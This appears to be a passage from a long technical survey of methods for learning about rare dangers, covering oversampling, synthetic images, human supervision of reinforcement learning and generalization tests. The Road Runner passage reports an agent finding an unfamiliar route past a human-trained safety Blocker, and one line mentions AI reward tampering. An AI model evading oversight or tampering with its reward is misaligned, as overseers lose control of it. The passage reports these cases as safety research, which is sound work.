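A model trained on many copies of the same rare cases may learn to recognise only those cases. Chawla, Bowyer and colleagues (2002), in *SMOTE*, showed this with decision trees, which sort cases by a series of simple thresholds. Their mammogram data had 260 calcifications among 11,183 samples. When they repeated the calcifications many times, the tree formed small, separate regions around individual cases. It recognised fewer calcifications in new data than a tree trained with their method, the Synthetic Minority Over-sampling Technique (SMOTE).

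SMOTE treats each case as a list of numbers. For a rare case $x_i$, the program finds the five most similar rare cases and picks one of them, $x_j$, at random. It then draws a random number $\lambda$ between 0 and 1 and adds the new case

$$x_{\text{new}} = x_i + \lambda\,(x_j - x_i),$$

with the label "rare". For the cases (6, 4) and (4, 3), $\lambda = 0.5$ gives (5, 3.5). The program repeats this until there are enough new cases.

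Earlier researchers had made extra training examples by rotating and skewing handwritten characters, which requires knowing that a rotated character keeps its meaning. Chawla and colleagues wanted a method less tied to one application, so they developed SMOTE, which relies only on the assumption that a point between two rare cases is also a rare case.

For some dangers, interpolating between two dangerous cases can produce a safe one. If a road has a ditch on each side, the records might contain six near-accidents, three with the van too far left and three with it too far right. Three of the five other cases each one can be paired with are on the opposite side, so about three in five of the new cases labelled dangerous will lie between the two edges. Some will be in the middle of the road, where the van is safest. Chawla and colleagues had a similar problem with a simulation of a can being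 crushed, in which the crushed part was the rare class. Interpolation could produce points under the surface that did not belong to that class, so they used less interpolation on that data.

Even when the assumption holds, SMOTE creates new cases between recorded ones, so it cannot produce a danger more extreme than any in the records. The gains in the original tests were also small. Chawla and colleagues measured the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a model ranks a random rare case above a random ordinary one. On eight datasets, the best amount of SMOTE combined with undersampling raised the AUC by 0.1 to 0.8 percentage points over undersampling alone.

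### What balancing does to probabilities

A model trained on balanced data overestimates the probability of danger because hazardous scenes are more common in training than in reality. In the example with 100 hazardous scenes, their true frequency is 0.1%, but their frequency in training is 50%. Suppose the model assigns a 99% probability of danger to each of 100 training examples, and this is correct for the balanced data. Then 99 of them are copies of hazardous scenes and one is an ordinary scene. Each hazardous scene appears 999 times in the balanced data, so the 99 copies represent only 99/999, or about 0.1, recorded scenes. The true probability is therefore about 0.1/1.1, or 9%.

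In general, if $q$ is the model's output, $\pi$ the true frequency of the danger and $\pi'$ its frequency in the training data, the corrected probability is

$$p = \frac{q\,\dfrac{\pi}{\pi'}}{q\,\dfrac{\pi}{\pi'} + (1-q)\,\dfrac{1-\pi}{1-\pi'}}.$$

| Output after balancing | True probability |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 90% | 0.9% |
| 99% | 9% |
| 99.9% | 50% |

The correction never changes the order of the cases, so it doesn't make the model better at telling dangerous scenes from safe ones. The correction also shows that balancing is often unnecessary. If a car should brake whenever the probability of a hazard exceeds 1%, engineers can train on the original data and set the threshold at 1%. After balancing, the equivalent threshold is 91%, and the usual default of 50% would make the car brake at a true probability of 0.1%.

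The formula is exact only if balancing changes how common the rare cases are without changing what they look like. Repetition and random undersampling meet this condition, but SMOTE does not.

### Risk models in medicine

Distorted probabilities matter in medicine because doctors use predicted risks to choose treatments. In *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models*, van den Goorbergh, van Smeden and colleagues (2022) estimated the risk that an ovarian tumour was malignant, using data on 3,369 premenopausal women, about 20% of whom had a malignant tumour. They trained logistic regression, a standard risk model, on the original data and on data balanced by undersampling, repetition or SMOTE.

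All the models ranked the patients about equally well, with an AUC of 0.79 to 0.80, but those trained on balanced data greatly overestimated the risk. The training data had 518 malignant and 2,177 benign tumours, so according to the formula, balancing should multiply the estimated odds of malignancy by 4.2. The measured overestimates fit this, corresponding to factors between about 3.7 and 4.5.

With a threshold of 50%, the model trained on the original data found only 31% of the malignant tumours. Lowering the threshold to 19%, the share of malignant tumours in the training data, had about the same effect as balancing the data, and both raised this to around 70%. In simulations where only 1% of patients had the disease, balancing made the predicted odds of disease at least 90 times too high. Recalibration, a later adjustment of the model's outputs, removed this average error, but after SMOTE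 the predicted risks for individual patients were still too extreme.

Later work mostly confirms the harm. Carriero, Luijken and colleagues (2025), in *The Harms of Class Imbalance Corrections for Machine Learning Based Prediction Models*, found the same overestimation in other kinds of model, and recalibration did not always correct it. Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues (2026), in *Tipping the Balance*, tested ten clinical datasets covering 605,842 patients. Balancing did not generally improve ranking and usually made the probabilities worse. In one case, undersampling raised the AUC for predicting low blood sugar in intensive care from 0.88 to 0.91, but it also raised the mean squared error of the probabilities from 0.016 to 0.118.

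Liu (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Resampling*, concludes that SMOTE does little harm. Across five datasets and two types of model built from decision trees, SMOTE raised the average gap between predicted and actual frequencies from 0.052 to 0.061. Recalibration on separate data reduced it to 0.021. The formula above did not help, probably because SMOTE also changes what the rare cases look like. Four of the five datasets had at most about three ordinary cases for each rare one, so balancing could not distort the odds much. The result is therefore weak evidence about dangers that occur once in 100,000 cases.

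Musayev makes a stronger case for SMOTE in *When Single-Dataset Conclusions Fail* (2026), which measured F1 scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, on 45 tasks, 30 of them artificial. SMOTE with a tuned threshold raised F1 by an average of 0.076, compared with 0.059 for a tuned threshold alone. The median gain was 0.026 for both, so SMOTE added little in a typical task. It helped small neural networks most and logistic regression hardly at all. On real credit card fraud data, it lowered the best model's score. F1 also depends only on the final yes-or-no decisions, so it can rise even if the predicted probabilities get worse.

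Intharah, Makjaroen and colleagues (2026), in *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic*, found 14 studies that compared probabilities with and without oversampling. Nine found that oversampling harmed the probabilities, four found no harm and one had mixed results. They conclude that oversampling does help weaker models find more rare cases at the default threshold. In their own tests with stronger models, tuning the threshold balanced missed cases and false alarms better than SMOTE did.

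They also read 110 applications of oversampling in full, and 46 had oversampled the data before setting the test cases aside. A synthetic training case can then lie between a training case and a test case, which makes the model look better on new cases than it is. More than 20 studies of premature birth had reported near-perfect predictions, but their accuracy fell sharply when other researchers set the test cases aside before oversampling.

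### Generated pictures of injuries

Interpolation works poorly on photographs because the midpoint between two pictures looks like a double exposure. A diffusion model, an image generator that turns random noise into a picture step by step, can produce a convincing new picture. It learns mostly from the large collection of pictures it was first trained on. Experts add a few pictures of the rare class for fine-tuning, and sometimes a written description.

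In *Limitations of Synthetic Data Generation in Specialized Data-Scarce Domains* (August 2026), Zhang, Hussing and colleagues tested such pictures for robots that search for casualties after a disaster. Their 362 photographs showed 211 actors and medical dummies with make-up injuries. Four hours of work typically yielded only 8 to 16 usable photographs. Three of the model's tasks were to detect severe bleeding, head injuries or torso injuries, and the other two were to decide whether an arm or a leg was uninjured, wounded or amputated.

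Zhang and colleagues used 70% of the people for training and the rest for testing, and enlarged each class to 2,000 training pictures. They compared seven generators with plain repetition and with AugMix, which applies random simple transformations to real pictures. StyleGAN, Stable Diffusion and DreamBooth learned from the whole training set and then produced new pictures. Img2Img, Img2Img combined with DreamBooth, and IP-Adapter made variations of individual photographs. OpenAI's gpt-image-1.5 worked only from written prompts.

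The score was macro-recall, the share of correct answers within each class, averaged over the classes. Without added pictures, the models always chose the most common class, which scores 50% with two classes and 33.3% with three. On arm injuries, AugMix reached 37.8% and repetition 39.4%, while six of the seven generators reached between 40.3% and 44.1%. But no generator did better than AugMix on every task. With the pictures from gpt-image-1.5, the model scored 82.5% on bleeding but only 47% on torso injuries, below the 50% it would get by always giving the same answer.

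These models used a fixed, pretrained network to process the pictures. Zhang and colleagues repeated the comparison with a network whose parameters were all trained on the task. The table shows the difference from AugMix in percentage points.

| Generator | Average | Legs | Arms | Torso | Head | Bleeding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IP-Adapter | +6.7 | −4.2 | −3.6 | +6.8 | +32.6 | +2.1 |
| Img2Img with DreamBooth | +4.2 | +2.7 | −0.9 | +8.9 | +9.3 | +1.2 |
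| Img2Img | +3.8 | +21.8 | −9.7 | +7.8 | +8.0 | −9.0 |
| StyleGAN | −2.2 | +5.3 | −20.5 | +8.6 | +2.5 | −7.0 |
| DreamBooth | −2.2 | +2.3 | −2.6 | −2.8 | +0.1 | −8.2 |
| Stable Diffusion | −4.7 | −9.5 | −5.1 | −4.6 | +0.1 | −4.6 |
| gpt-image-1.5 | −13.7 | +4.7 | −26.9 | −23.1 | −7.9 | −15.2 |

Every generator lost to AugMix on at least one task, and the success of gpt-image-1.5 on bleeding disappeared. Still, the three methods that alter real photographs beat AugMix by roughly 4 to 7 points on average, so the table doesn't show that generated pictures are useless. The comparison is also noisy, because each task had only about 110 test pictures and one split into training and test data. If a class has ten test pictures, one more correct answer raises the score on a two-class task by 5 points.

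Zhang and colleagues describe three ways in which the generators failed:

- **Copying or collapse.** Some StyleGAN pictures nearly duplicated training photographs, and others were blurred averages.
- **Drift.** Stable Diffusion often produced pictures that no longer fitted the injury, and some IP-Adapter pictures had impossible anatomy.
- **Easy cases.** Many convincing pictures showed clean, obvious injuries in good light. Zhang and colleagues picked about 50 of the best pictures from each of several generators and gave them to models trained on real photographs with AugMix. Recall was 11% to 45% higher on these pictures than on comparable real ones.

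In the third failure, the generated pictures add examples that the model can already classify and few of the difficult ones it needs. This failure is the hardest to notice because a person checking the pictures would approve them.

Zhang and colleagues also ran a test on photographs of welds, starting with 500 real pictures per class. AugMix scored 80.5%, and the five generators they tried scored between 75.4% and 77.8%, so a shortage of real pictures does not fully explain the generators' lower scores. The researchers did not tune each generator as far as possible, and better settings might change the ranking.

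### Where generated cases helped

Dushenev, Karpov and colleagues (2026) report large gains from a similar method in *Few-Shot Synthetic Data Generation with Diffusion Models for Downstream Vision Tasks*. They fine-tuned a diffusion model on about 50 real pictures of a rare class, either a disease on chest X-rays or cracks in magnetic tiles. The table compares training a classifier on the real pictures alone with training it on the real pictures plus four generated pictures for each real one of the rare class. PR-AUC measures how well the classifier ranks rare cases above ordinary ones across all thresholds.

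| Task | F1, real only | F1, with generated | PR-AUC, real only | PR-AUC, with generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 0.193 | 0.686 | 0.846 | 0.677 |
| Tile cracks | 0.051 | 0.296 | 0.141 | 0.313 |

On the X-rays, F1 more than tripled while the ranking got worse. The model trained on real pictures already ranked the patients well but classified too few of them as ill, so a lower threshold might have produced much of the same gain in F1. On the tiles, the ranking improved too, so the model probably learned something about cracks from the generated ones.

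The choice of baseline explains part of the disagreement with Zhang and colleagues. Dushenev and colleagues gave the rare class more weight in the loss, but they report no comparison with repetition or simple transformations. In the injury study's arm task, training with pictures from most of the generators also beat training on real pictures alone. X-rays and factory photographs also usually come from fixed cameras under controlled conditions, so 50 of them may show most of the variation that matters, while the injury photographs vary in light, dirt, camera angle and what hides the wound.

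A generator can also use variation from related common cases. *One-shot synthesis of rare gastrointestinal lesions improves diagnostic accuracy and clinical training* (2025) describes a system that combines one picture of a rare gut lesion with many pictures and written reports of common diseases. The generated lesions improved detection at low false-alarm rates.

The 2,000 prompts for gpt-image-1.5 varied the casualty's age, gender and background, but the pictures of injuries had little of the dirt, poor light and awkward camera angles that made the real ones difficult. An expert could have described this missing variation directly.

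## Human judgements of imagined dangers, 2016 to 2026

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent produces its own training data, so nobody has to label examples. The agent acts, receives a number (the reward) that measures how well it is doing, and adjusts its parameters to make actions that led to high rewards more likely. But it learns that an action is disastrous only by trying that action or a similar one. A car that learned to drive this way would have to hit pedestrians before it learned to avoid them. From 2016 on, researchers tried to replace some of these experiences with human judgement, including judgement of events that had never happened.

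### Transcripts of events that never happened

*Learning with catastrophes* (2016), by the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano, frames the problem in general terms. It defines a catastrophe as an event so bad that it must not happen even once. An agent acts in a series of episodes, and each episode leaves a transcript of what the agent observed and did. During training, developers can show any transcript to a judge, who decides whether it is catastrophic, but in real use there is no time to ask.

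The judge can also assess invented transcripts, so training can start before the agent has acted in the real world. A transcript counts as catastrophic only if the agent's decision is terrible and its observations are plausible, since the agent isn't expected to handle situations that could never occur.

With unlimited judgements, developers could run the agent in every possible environment, add each catastrophic transcript to the training data with a reward of −1, and repeat until they found no more. Christiano noted that this process ends if the agent is a competent learner. The search is difficult because an environment that can respond in 10 ways at each of 20 steps gives $10^{20}$ sequences to check. Christiano suggested replacing it with adversarial training, which rewards a second program for inventing situations that make the agent fail, but he did not expect this to be enough by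 itself.

Any way of shortening the search requires some idea of where catastrophes lie. *Online Learning 2*, a later post on the same problem, gives conditions under which an agent can learn to avoid them, but says that even a partly true hypothesis about where they lie may be very hard to find.

### Learning to fear past catastrophes

An agent that has experienced a catastrophe may also forget it. Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2016), in *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear*, demonstrated this with a game that has an obvious solution. A player on a slope moves a small step left or right each turn and earns more reward higher up, but falls off if it goes past the top. The researchers trained a deep Q-network, a neural network that estimates the total future reward of each possible action, to play the game. It quickly learned to turn back near the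 top, but as training continued, it began moving uphill every turn and fell off again.

The cause is that the training distribution changes as the agent improves. Once the agent avoids the edge, states near it make up an ever smaller share of the data, and nothing keeps the network's estimates for those states correct. A large penalty for falling does not help for long, because the examples that contain it disappear too. Lipton and colleagues also tried replaying stored catastrophes more often, a form of oversampling, and found no improvement.

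Their remedy, intrinsic fear, adds a second network $F$ that predicts the probability of a catastrophe within the next few steps. After each catastrophe, the program puts the states that led up to it in a "danger" store and the earlier states of that episode in a "safe" store. Half of each training batch for $F$ comes from each store, so dangerous states never become rare. When the agent moves to a new state $s'$ and receives reward $r$, training pushes its estimate for the action it took towards

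$$r + \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - \lambda F(s'),$$

where $Q(s',a')$ is the estimated future reward of action $a'$ in the new state and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the fear. In the slope game a step earns at most 1 and $\lambda$ was 40, so a predicted danger of 50% cost 20.

With this penalty, every network stopped falling within 14 games. In a game of balancing a pole on a cart, a warning from $F$ only five steps ahead came too late to save the pole, so Lipton and colleagues used 20. Intrinsic fear clearly improved play on the Atari games Asteroids and Freeway, and on Asteroids the agent also lost fewer lives. On Seaquest, the agent scored more points but lost lives about as often as before.

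Fear can also make an agent too cautious. Lipton and colleagues assume that rewards lie between 0 and 1 and that the best strategy spends at most a share $\varepsilon$ of its time in danger. They prove that an accurate fear model then lowers the average reward by at most $\lambda\varepsilon$, where $\lambda$ is the strength of the fear. With $\varepsilon = 1\%$, the loss is at most 0.005 for $\lambda = 0.5$ but could reach 0.4 for $\lambda = 40$, so the guarantee is weak when $\lambda$ is large.

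The method needs very little expert knowledge, only the ability to recognise a catastrophe after it happens. But the danger store starts empty, and the agent has to fill it by failing. *Avoiding Death through Fear Intrinsic Conditioning* (2025) continues this work with an agent that recalls earlier interactions to estimate how much fear a situation calls for, so its fear also depends on experience.

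### Blocking dangerous actions

A human supervisor can stop an agent just before a catastrophe. In *Trial without Error* (2017), Saunders, Sastry and colleagues tested this on three Atari games, defining certain outcomes as catastrophic. For the first four and a half hours, a person watched every frame of a slowed-down game. When the agent chose a catastrophic action, the person substituted a safe one and the agent received a penalty. The researchers then used the recorded decisions as labelled examples to train a neural network, the Blocker, which permanently replaced the person.

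In Pong and Space Invaders, the agents learned to play well without causing a catastrophe. The Pong Blocker even stopped a different agent that Saunders and colleagues had previously rewarded for causing the catastrophe. They also trained agents with the penalty but no blocking, and these agents never stopped causing catastrophes. To find out why, the researchers measured how often a skilled Pong agent still attempted the forbidden action while the Blocker was active.

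| Attempts per game of Pong | Agent chooses with some randomness | Agent always takes its top-rated action |
|---|---|---|
| Training continues | 0.012 | 0.079 |
| Training switched off | 0.003 | 0 |

Removing the randomness did not help while training continued, which suggests that forgetting was the cause. During training, the probability that the agent would choose a catastrophic action drifted between one in a billion and 30%.

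In the third game, Road Runner, the catastrophe was losing a life on the first level. Dying at the right moment lets the agent repeat that level, where points are easier to earn than on the next. The Blocker prevented the usual way of dying. After 16 million frames, the agent discovered that it could die by waiting for its pursuer in the top right corner of the screen, a position that looked unlike the Blocker's training examples. The death rate rose almost to that of an agent without oversight. Saunders and colleagues then spent 20 minutes correcting labels among the 20,000 training frames and retrained the Blocker, which cut the rate from 0.002 deaths per frame to 0.0001, still about 100 deaths in a million frames.

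An ordinary test set would not have revealed this gap. The agent benefited from whatever the Blocker missed, so its random exploration amounted to a search for out-of-distribution cases.

Even this much protection took a lot of labour. The time a person must spend watching is

$$C = t \times \rho \times N,$$

where $t$ is the time per observation, $N$ the number of catastrophic examples that the Blocker needs, and $\rho$ the number of observations for each catastrophic one. In Pong these were 0.8 seconds, 120 and 166, which gives about 4.4 hours. Once the agent had learned to avoid the catastrophe, $\rho$ rose to about 100,000. Supervising an agent that was this careful from the start would have taken 110 days. The shortage that Liu and Feng describe in driving, where safer systems yield fewer dangerous events to learn from, therefore also applies to the supervisor's examples.

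The agent could also avoid all three catastrophes at the last moment, so the supervisor needed no skill at the game. Blocking is less useful when the fatal mistake comes hundreds of frames before the accident.

Work on human intervention has since moved to physical robots, as in *Data-Efficient Learning from Human Interventions for Mobile Robots* (2025). *UniIntervene++* (2026) addresses the human effort that supervision takes. It uses a second agent, which keeps learning alongside the robot's own agent and decides when to intervene, what to do instead and when to hand back control. People can still take over, which is sensible because a learned supervisor may also fail to recognise an unfamiliar danger.

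### Asking people about invented behaviour

Saunders and colleagues suggested that an agent with a good model of the world might learn what is catastrophic without trying it, just as chemists avoid substances to which nobody has ever been exposed. *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2019) introduced a method of this kind called ReQueST. A program uses a simulator, usually one learned from recorded behaviour, to invent short sequences of behaviour, and a person labels each step as good, unsafe or neutral. These labels are used to train a reward model, a group of neural networks that predicts how the person would judge new situations. The agent acts only after this training, choosing the actions that the simulator and the reward model together rate highest.

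The program does not invent sequences at random. It looks for the sequence $\tau$ that maximises

$$J(\tau) + \lambda \log p(\tau),$$

where $p(\tau)$ is the simulator's estimate of how likely the sequence is, and $\lambda$ sets how realistic it must be. $J$ measures how informative a label would be, and ReQueST uses four versions of it:

- **Uncertainty.** The networks in the reward model disagree about the sequence.
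- **High predicted reward.** The person can catch behaviour that the model wrongly considers good.
- **Low predicted reward.** The person sees more unsafe behaviour than the records contain.
- **Novelty.** The sequence differs from those already labelled.

In one test, the agent had to reach a goal on a square map without entering a trap. It started on the goal's side of the map during training and near the trap afterwards. ReQueST's reward model correctly classified every unsafe position, and the agent never entered the trap. Reward models trained only on behaviour in the training environment missed all the unsafe positions, and their agents failed 75% of the time. In a car-racing game, leaving out the low-reward sequences hurt results most, because cars rarely left the road in the other sequences.

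These results show that the questions were well chosen, but they give little evidence about dangers missing from the simulator. For the map test, Reddy and colleagues wrote the simulator by hand and set $\lambda$ to zero, so the program could ask about any point, including points inside the trap. In another test, they trained a classifier on the handwritten digits 5 to 9 and tested it on 0 to 4, but the image generator that produced the questions had learned from all ten digits. In both tests, the simulator could produce the missing cases from the start. The tests also used programs, which always gave the correct label, in place of people.

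### A simulator learned from careful people

A follow-up by Rahtz, Varma and colleagues (2022), *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback*, removed some of these advantages. Their agent saw a three-dimensional scene through its own camera and had to collect apples on a platform without falling off the edge. Twenty contractors spent 160 hours exploring the platform, and a neural network learned from their recordings to predict what the camera would show after each action. Contractors spent another 10 hours judging invented video clips, drawing a curve under each one to show how well the agent was doing. They drew the lowest value as soon as the agent came near the edge.

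ReQueST led to 3 to 20 times fewer falls during training than ordinary reinforcement learning, whose agent fell more than 900 times even in the best case. All the falls in ReQueST's training were contractors' mistakes. The ReQueST agent collected two of the three apples on average, while the ordinary agent collected all three.

In the most informative test, the researchers removed every recording that contained a fall and repeated the whole process, including the human judgements. The new agent was about as safe as before. People had marked the area near the edge as bad, so the agent could learn to avoid it even though the simulator's training data contained no falls. This is better evidence than the map or digit experiments that human judgement can cover a danger absent from the recordings.

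The method, however, depends on a visible warning zone between safe and unsafe states. Rahtz and colleagues give the example of a robot holding a porcelain cup high above a stone floor, where the situation can go from safe to unsafe in an instant. They suggest training the simulator on falling plastic cups, in the hope that what it learns carries over to porcelain. People must also recognise the danger when they see it, and they may not notice a future AI system tampering with its own reward.

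The learned simulator was too unreliable for checking beforehand whether the finished agent was safe. Apples appeared and disappeared, and long sequences sometimes turned into a jumble of colours. Rahtz and colleagues chose the reward model's settings by testing agents in the actual environment, which they point out would not be possible where accidents are real. The same question of fidelity applies to the much larger simulators that generate traffic hazards for self-driving cars.

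### Difficult examples written by people

When the data is text, a person can write a dangerous case without a simulator. *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) used this approach in an experiment that Christiano had proposed. A language model continued short stories by one sentence, and a classifier had to reject every continuation in which somebody was injured. The researchers treated each fictional injury that the classifier missed as a catastrophe.

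The classifier first trained on 166,210 labelled story excerpts. Contractors then wrote descriptions of injuries that it missed, another language model paraphrased these, and the contractors produced more with a tool that highlighted influential words and suggested replacements. In one example that the original classifier missed, a character insists that his hand is fine and another replies that it is his only one. After each round, a new classifier trained on the collected examples. The training set stayed the same size, so any gain came from the kind of examples rather than their number.

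| | Original classifier | After all three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Time to find a missed injury by hand | 20 minutes | 44 minutes |
| Time to find one with the tool | 13 minutes | 26 minutes |
| Injuries missed in ordinary held-out text | 2 of 2,447 | 2 of 2,447 |

The classifier became about twice as hard to fool, including by attackers without the tool. Its performance on ordinary text did not measurably change, but the test was too small to rule out an effect. A classifier that missed half as many injuries would on average make one mistake instead of two, and chance alone could produce that difference.

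The low error rate on ordinary text came largely from a strict threshold. The classifier rejected any continuation that it gave more than about a 0.2% chance of being injurious, which also excluded about a quarter of the harmless ones. These unnecessary rejections mattered little because the language model could always write another sentence. A car has no similar way to make up for braking in a quarter of all harmless scenes.

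The examples also varied with who wrote them. Against the improved classifier, contractors mostly found borderline cases, such as a dead character meeting her father in the afterlife, which implies that he has died too. Researchers using the same tool found injuries that were more blatant and that the classifier still missed, partly because they searched in different ways. If one group takes longer to find failures, its methods have therefore become less effective, but the classifier may still have other gaps. Redwood Research, the laboratory that ran the experiment, had hoped for a system that never produced text describing an injury, as far as anyone could tell, and acknowledged in a review of the project that it had fallen short.

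## What networks carry over to cases they have not seen, 2018 to 2025

The people who wrote examples of injuries for Redwood Research's classifier could not cover every possible injury, so they relied on the classifier to generalize from their examples. Almost anyone who trains a model on constructed examples does the same. Researchers can measure how well a network generalizes by leaving one kind of case out of the training data and then testing the network on it. From 2018 on, several groups ran such controlled tests on deep networks, mostly with pictures and in one case with tropical storms.

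### Two kinds of noise

In *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks* (2018), Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues trained networks to sort photographs into 16 categories such as dog, car and chair. Random guessing would be right 6.25% of the time. They trained one network on photographs with uniform noise, which makes each pixel brighter or darker by a random amount, and another on photographs with salt-and-pepper noise, which turns randomly chosen pixels black or white. The two kinds of noise look much alike to people.

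Networks trained on a single distortion did very well on it, better than human observers, who saw each picture for a fifth of a second. But the network trained on salt-and-pepper noise was close to chance on uniform noise, and vice versa. Training on other distortions, such as blurring or rotation, slightly improved performance on a few of the rest and worsened it on some others.

More variety in training did not solve the problem. Geirhos and colleagues trained two networks on eight of the experiment's nine types of picture, leaving out uniform noise for one and salt-and-pepper noise for the other. Both networks did well on all eight types but were right only 11% to 14% of the time on the missing noise, whereas a network trained on that noise was right more than 70% of the time. All these networks had the same design and were trained on about a fifth of ImageNet, a standard collection of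 photographs, so the exact figures might differ for larger networks.

### Why augmentation still raises test scores

Data augmentation nevertheless improves scores on tests whose distortions are missing from the training data. ImageNet-C, a widely used test, applies 15 kinds of disturbance to photographs, including noise, blur and artificial fog. Developers usually exclude these 15 from their training transformations to keep the test fair. Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021) show in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness* that this is not enough. Networks they trained on pictures overlaid with shifted copies of themselves did better on motion blur, which was not in the training data, because such an overlay looks like a blur. Networks trained with colour changes did not improve on motion blur.

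To measure this similarity, Mintun and colleagues feed pictures into an ordinary network before and after a transformation $t$ and record how much the values in its last hidden layer change. The average change over 100 pictures is $f(t)$. The distance between a training method and a test disturbance $c$ is then

$$d = \min_{a \in A} \big\lVert f(a) - \bar f(c) \big\rVert,$$

where $A$ is a sample of 100,000 transformations that the training method might apply and $\bar f(c)$ is the average of $f$ over many versions of the disturbance. Only the closest transformation counts, because a network can learn from examples that make up a tiny part of its training. When Mintun and colleagues trained networks on a mixture of motion blur and impulse noise, the error on impulse noise stayed low until the mixture contained almost none of it. A few constructed examples of a rare danger may therefore be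 enough, provided that they are of the right kind.

They then trained a network with each of the 512 combinations of nine simple transformations. A smaller distance clearly went with a lower error for 12 of the 15 disturbances.

If similarity explains the good scores, the scores should drop on a test with unfamiliar disturbances. Mintun and colleagues programmed 30 new disturbances and kept the 10 that differed most from those in ImageNet-C. They adjusted the strength so that a network trained with only standard augmentation scored about the same on both tests, and they settled on the selection method before looking at how the other training methods performed.

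| Training method | Error on ImageNet-C | Error on the new test |
|---|---|---|
| Standard augmentation only | 58.1% | 57.7% |
| AutoAugment | 55.0% | 55.7% |
| AugMix | 49.2% | 52.4% |
| Patch Gaussian | 49.3% | 56.6% |
| DeepAugment with AugMix | 41.0% | 48.3% |

Patch Gaussian, which adds noise to square patches of the picture, lowered the error by 8.8 points on the old test but by only 1.1 on the new one. The more varied AugMix lowered it by 8.9 points on the old test and 5.3 on the new one, so broad augmentation carried over better than narrow augmentation. Even the best method was uneven, cutting the error by 31 points on one new disturbance, a regular wave pattern, but by only about 2 on another, called inverse sparkles.

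### From common classes to rare ones

A set of driving images may contain thousands of cars in fog, rain and low sun but only five horses on the road, all in clear daylight. If a network has learned from the cars that weather doesn't change what an object is, it could in principle apply this to horses. Zhou, Tajwar and colleagues (2022), in *Do Deep Networks Transfer Invariances Across Classes?*, tested whether networks do this.

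The experiments used pictures of handwritten Japanese characters, with examples removed until the most common character had 4,828 and the rarest had 5. In one version of the data, every picture was rotated by a random angle. In two others, the brightness of the background or the thickness of the strokes was changed. None of these changes affects which character a picture shows, and each applies to all characters alike.

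After training, they transformed new pictures in the same way and measured how much the network's answer changed. If the network gives class $j$ the probability $p_j$ before the transformation and $p'_j$ after it, the change is

$$\sum_j p_j \log \frac{p_j}{p'_j}.$$

This is zero if the transformation makes no difference. If the probability the network assigns to one of two characters falls from 90% to 50%, the result is 0.37.

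The rarer the character, the more the network's answers changed under all three transformations. Showing the rare characters more often during training reduced the problem but did not remove it, because repeating the same pictures adds no new angles. Zhou and colleagues also built a dataset in which every character had the same number of original pictures, but the common characters had more rotated versions of them. The pattern stayed the same, so the rare characters mainly lacked variety.

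Their remedy is to train a generative network on the whole collection without class labels. The network learns how pictures vary in general, for example in lighting and background, and can then vary a picture from a rare class without changing its label. The table shows accuracy averaged over classes, so a rare class counts as much as a common one.

| Pictures | Rare classes shown more often | With generated variations as well |
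|---|---|---|
| German traffic signs | 64.5% | 75.2% |
| CIFAR-10 (10 kinds of object) | 74.3% | 77.3% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 kinds of object) | 41.0% | 42.7% |
| TinyImageNet (200 kinds of object) | 17.0% | 17.4% |

The gain is largest for traffic signs, which appear in all kinds of light and weather. A loss function designed for unbalanced data improved accuracy on the signs to 77.3%, and adding the variations raised it to 81.4%. The variations did not help on iNaturalist, a collection of 8,142 species, possibly because the generator blurred the small differences between species. When Zhou and colleagues varied the common signs as well as the rare ones, accuracy was only 66.2%, because the generated pictures were worse than the real ones that the common classes already had.

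On both CIFAR collections, a standard set of hand-written transformations did better than the generator when combined with the ordinary loss (78.8% and 45.5%). Zhou and colleagues did not try to teach their generator rotation, because they knew of no such network that had learned it, but a programmer can write a rotation in a line or two of code. A learned generator is therefore most useful for changes experts recognise but cannot easily program, such as a different background. It also helps only with changes that affect all classes in the same way, so it cannot learn from pictures of cars how a horse looks when it rears.

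### Testing an invariance between the training pictures

Zhou and colleagues' generator needs a labelled picture to start from. Dimnaku and colleagues, including Abu-Mostafa, instead generate entirely new pictures and use them without labels, as in the original method of hints.

The method first trains an image generator, StyleGAN3, on the classifier's training pictures. The classifier then alternates between two kinds of training step. In the first, it learns from labelled pictures with ordinary augmentation. In the second, the generator produces new pictures, the program makes a transformed copy of each, and the loss penalises any difference between the classifier's outputs for the two versions. The transformation is a mirroring with a slight shift and rotation, a change of brightness and colour, or a crop.

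The generated pictures extend this penalty, which ordinary augmentation applies only at the recorded pictures, to the gaps between them.

Dimnaku and colleagues compared this method with ordinary augmentation that used the same transformations. They trained two types of network to distinguish car models, aircraft, birds and flowers. Accuracy, averaged over the three transformations, was higher with this method in all eight comparisons, by 0.07 to 1.3 percentage points. The largest gain from a single transformation was 2.1 points, for aircraft with changed brightness and colour.

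These gains are small compared with the improvement in consistency. The measured difference between the two answers, which had ranged from 0.18 to 0.77, fell to less than 0.001. The networks had almost completely learned the invariance, yet in one case they still misidentified about 15% of the aircraft. A network can satisfy the hint by giving the same wrong answer to both versions of a picture, as in the braking example.

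On chest X-rays, the method reduced squared error by an average of 1.3%, with improvements in seven of nine categories. Dimnaku and colleagues used only small shifts and rotations, because the brightness of an X-ray can be medically meaningful and cropping might remove the evidence of a disease. The method therefore still needs an expert to decide which changes to an image leave its correct label the same.

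The generator also has to be good. In a test with car pictures, accuracy rose from 91.1% without hints to 92.1% with the best generator, but a poor generator brought no gain. Since the generator learns from the same pictures as the classifier, it mostly produces more pictures of the same kinds. The test pictures came from the same collections too, so the results do not show whether the invariance holds for a kind of object missing from the data.

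### Storms stronger than any in the training data

All these tests concern changes that should not affect the answer. But many dangers are stronger versions of something familiar, and the right answer must become more extreme as the danger does. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues tested this in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* (2025), using FourCastNet, a neural network that forecasts the weather. It takes the state of the atmosphere, predicts the state six hours later, and repeats this step to forecast several days ahead. They use "gray swan" to mean an event that is physically possible but stronger than anything in the training data.

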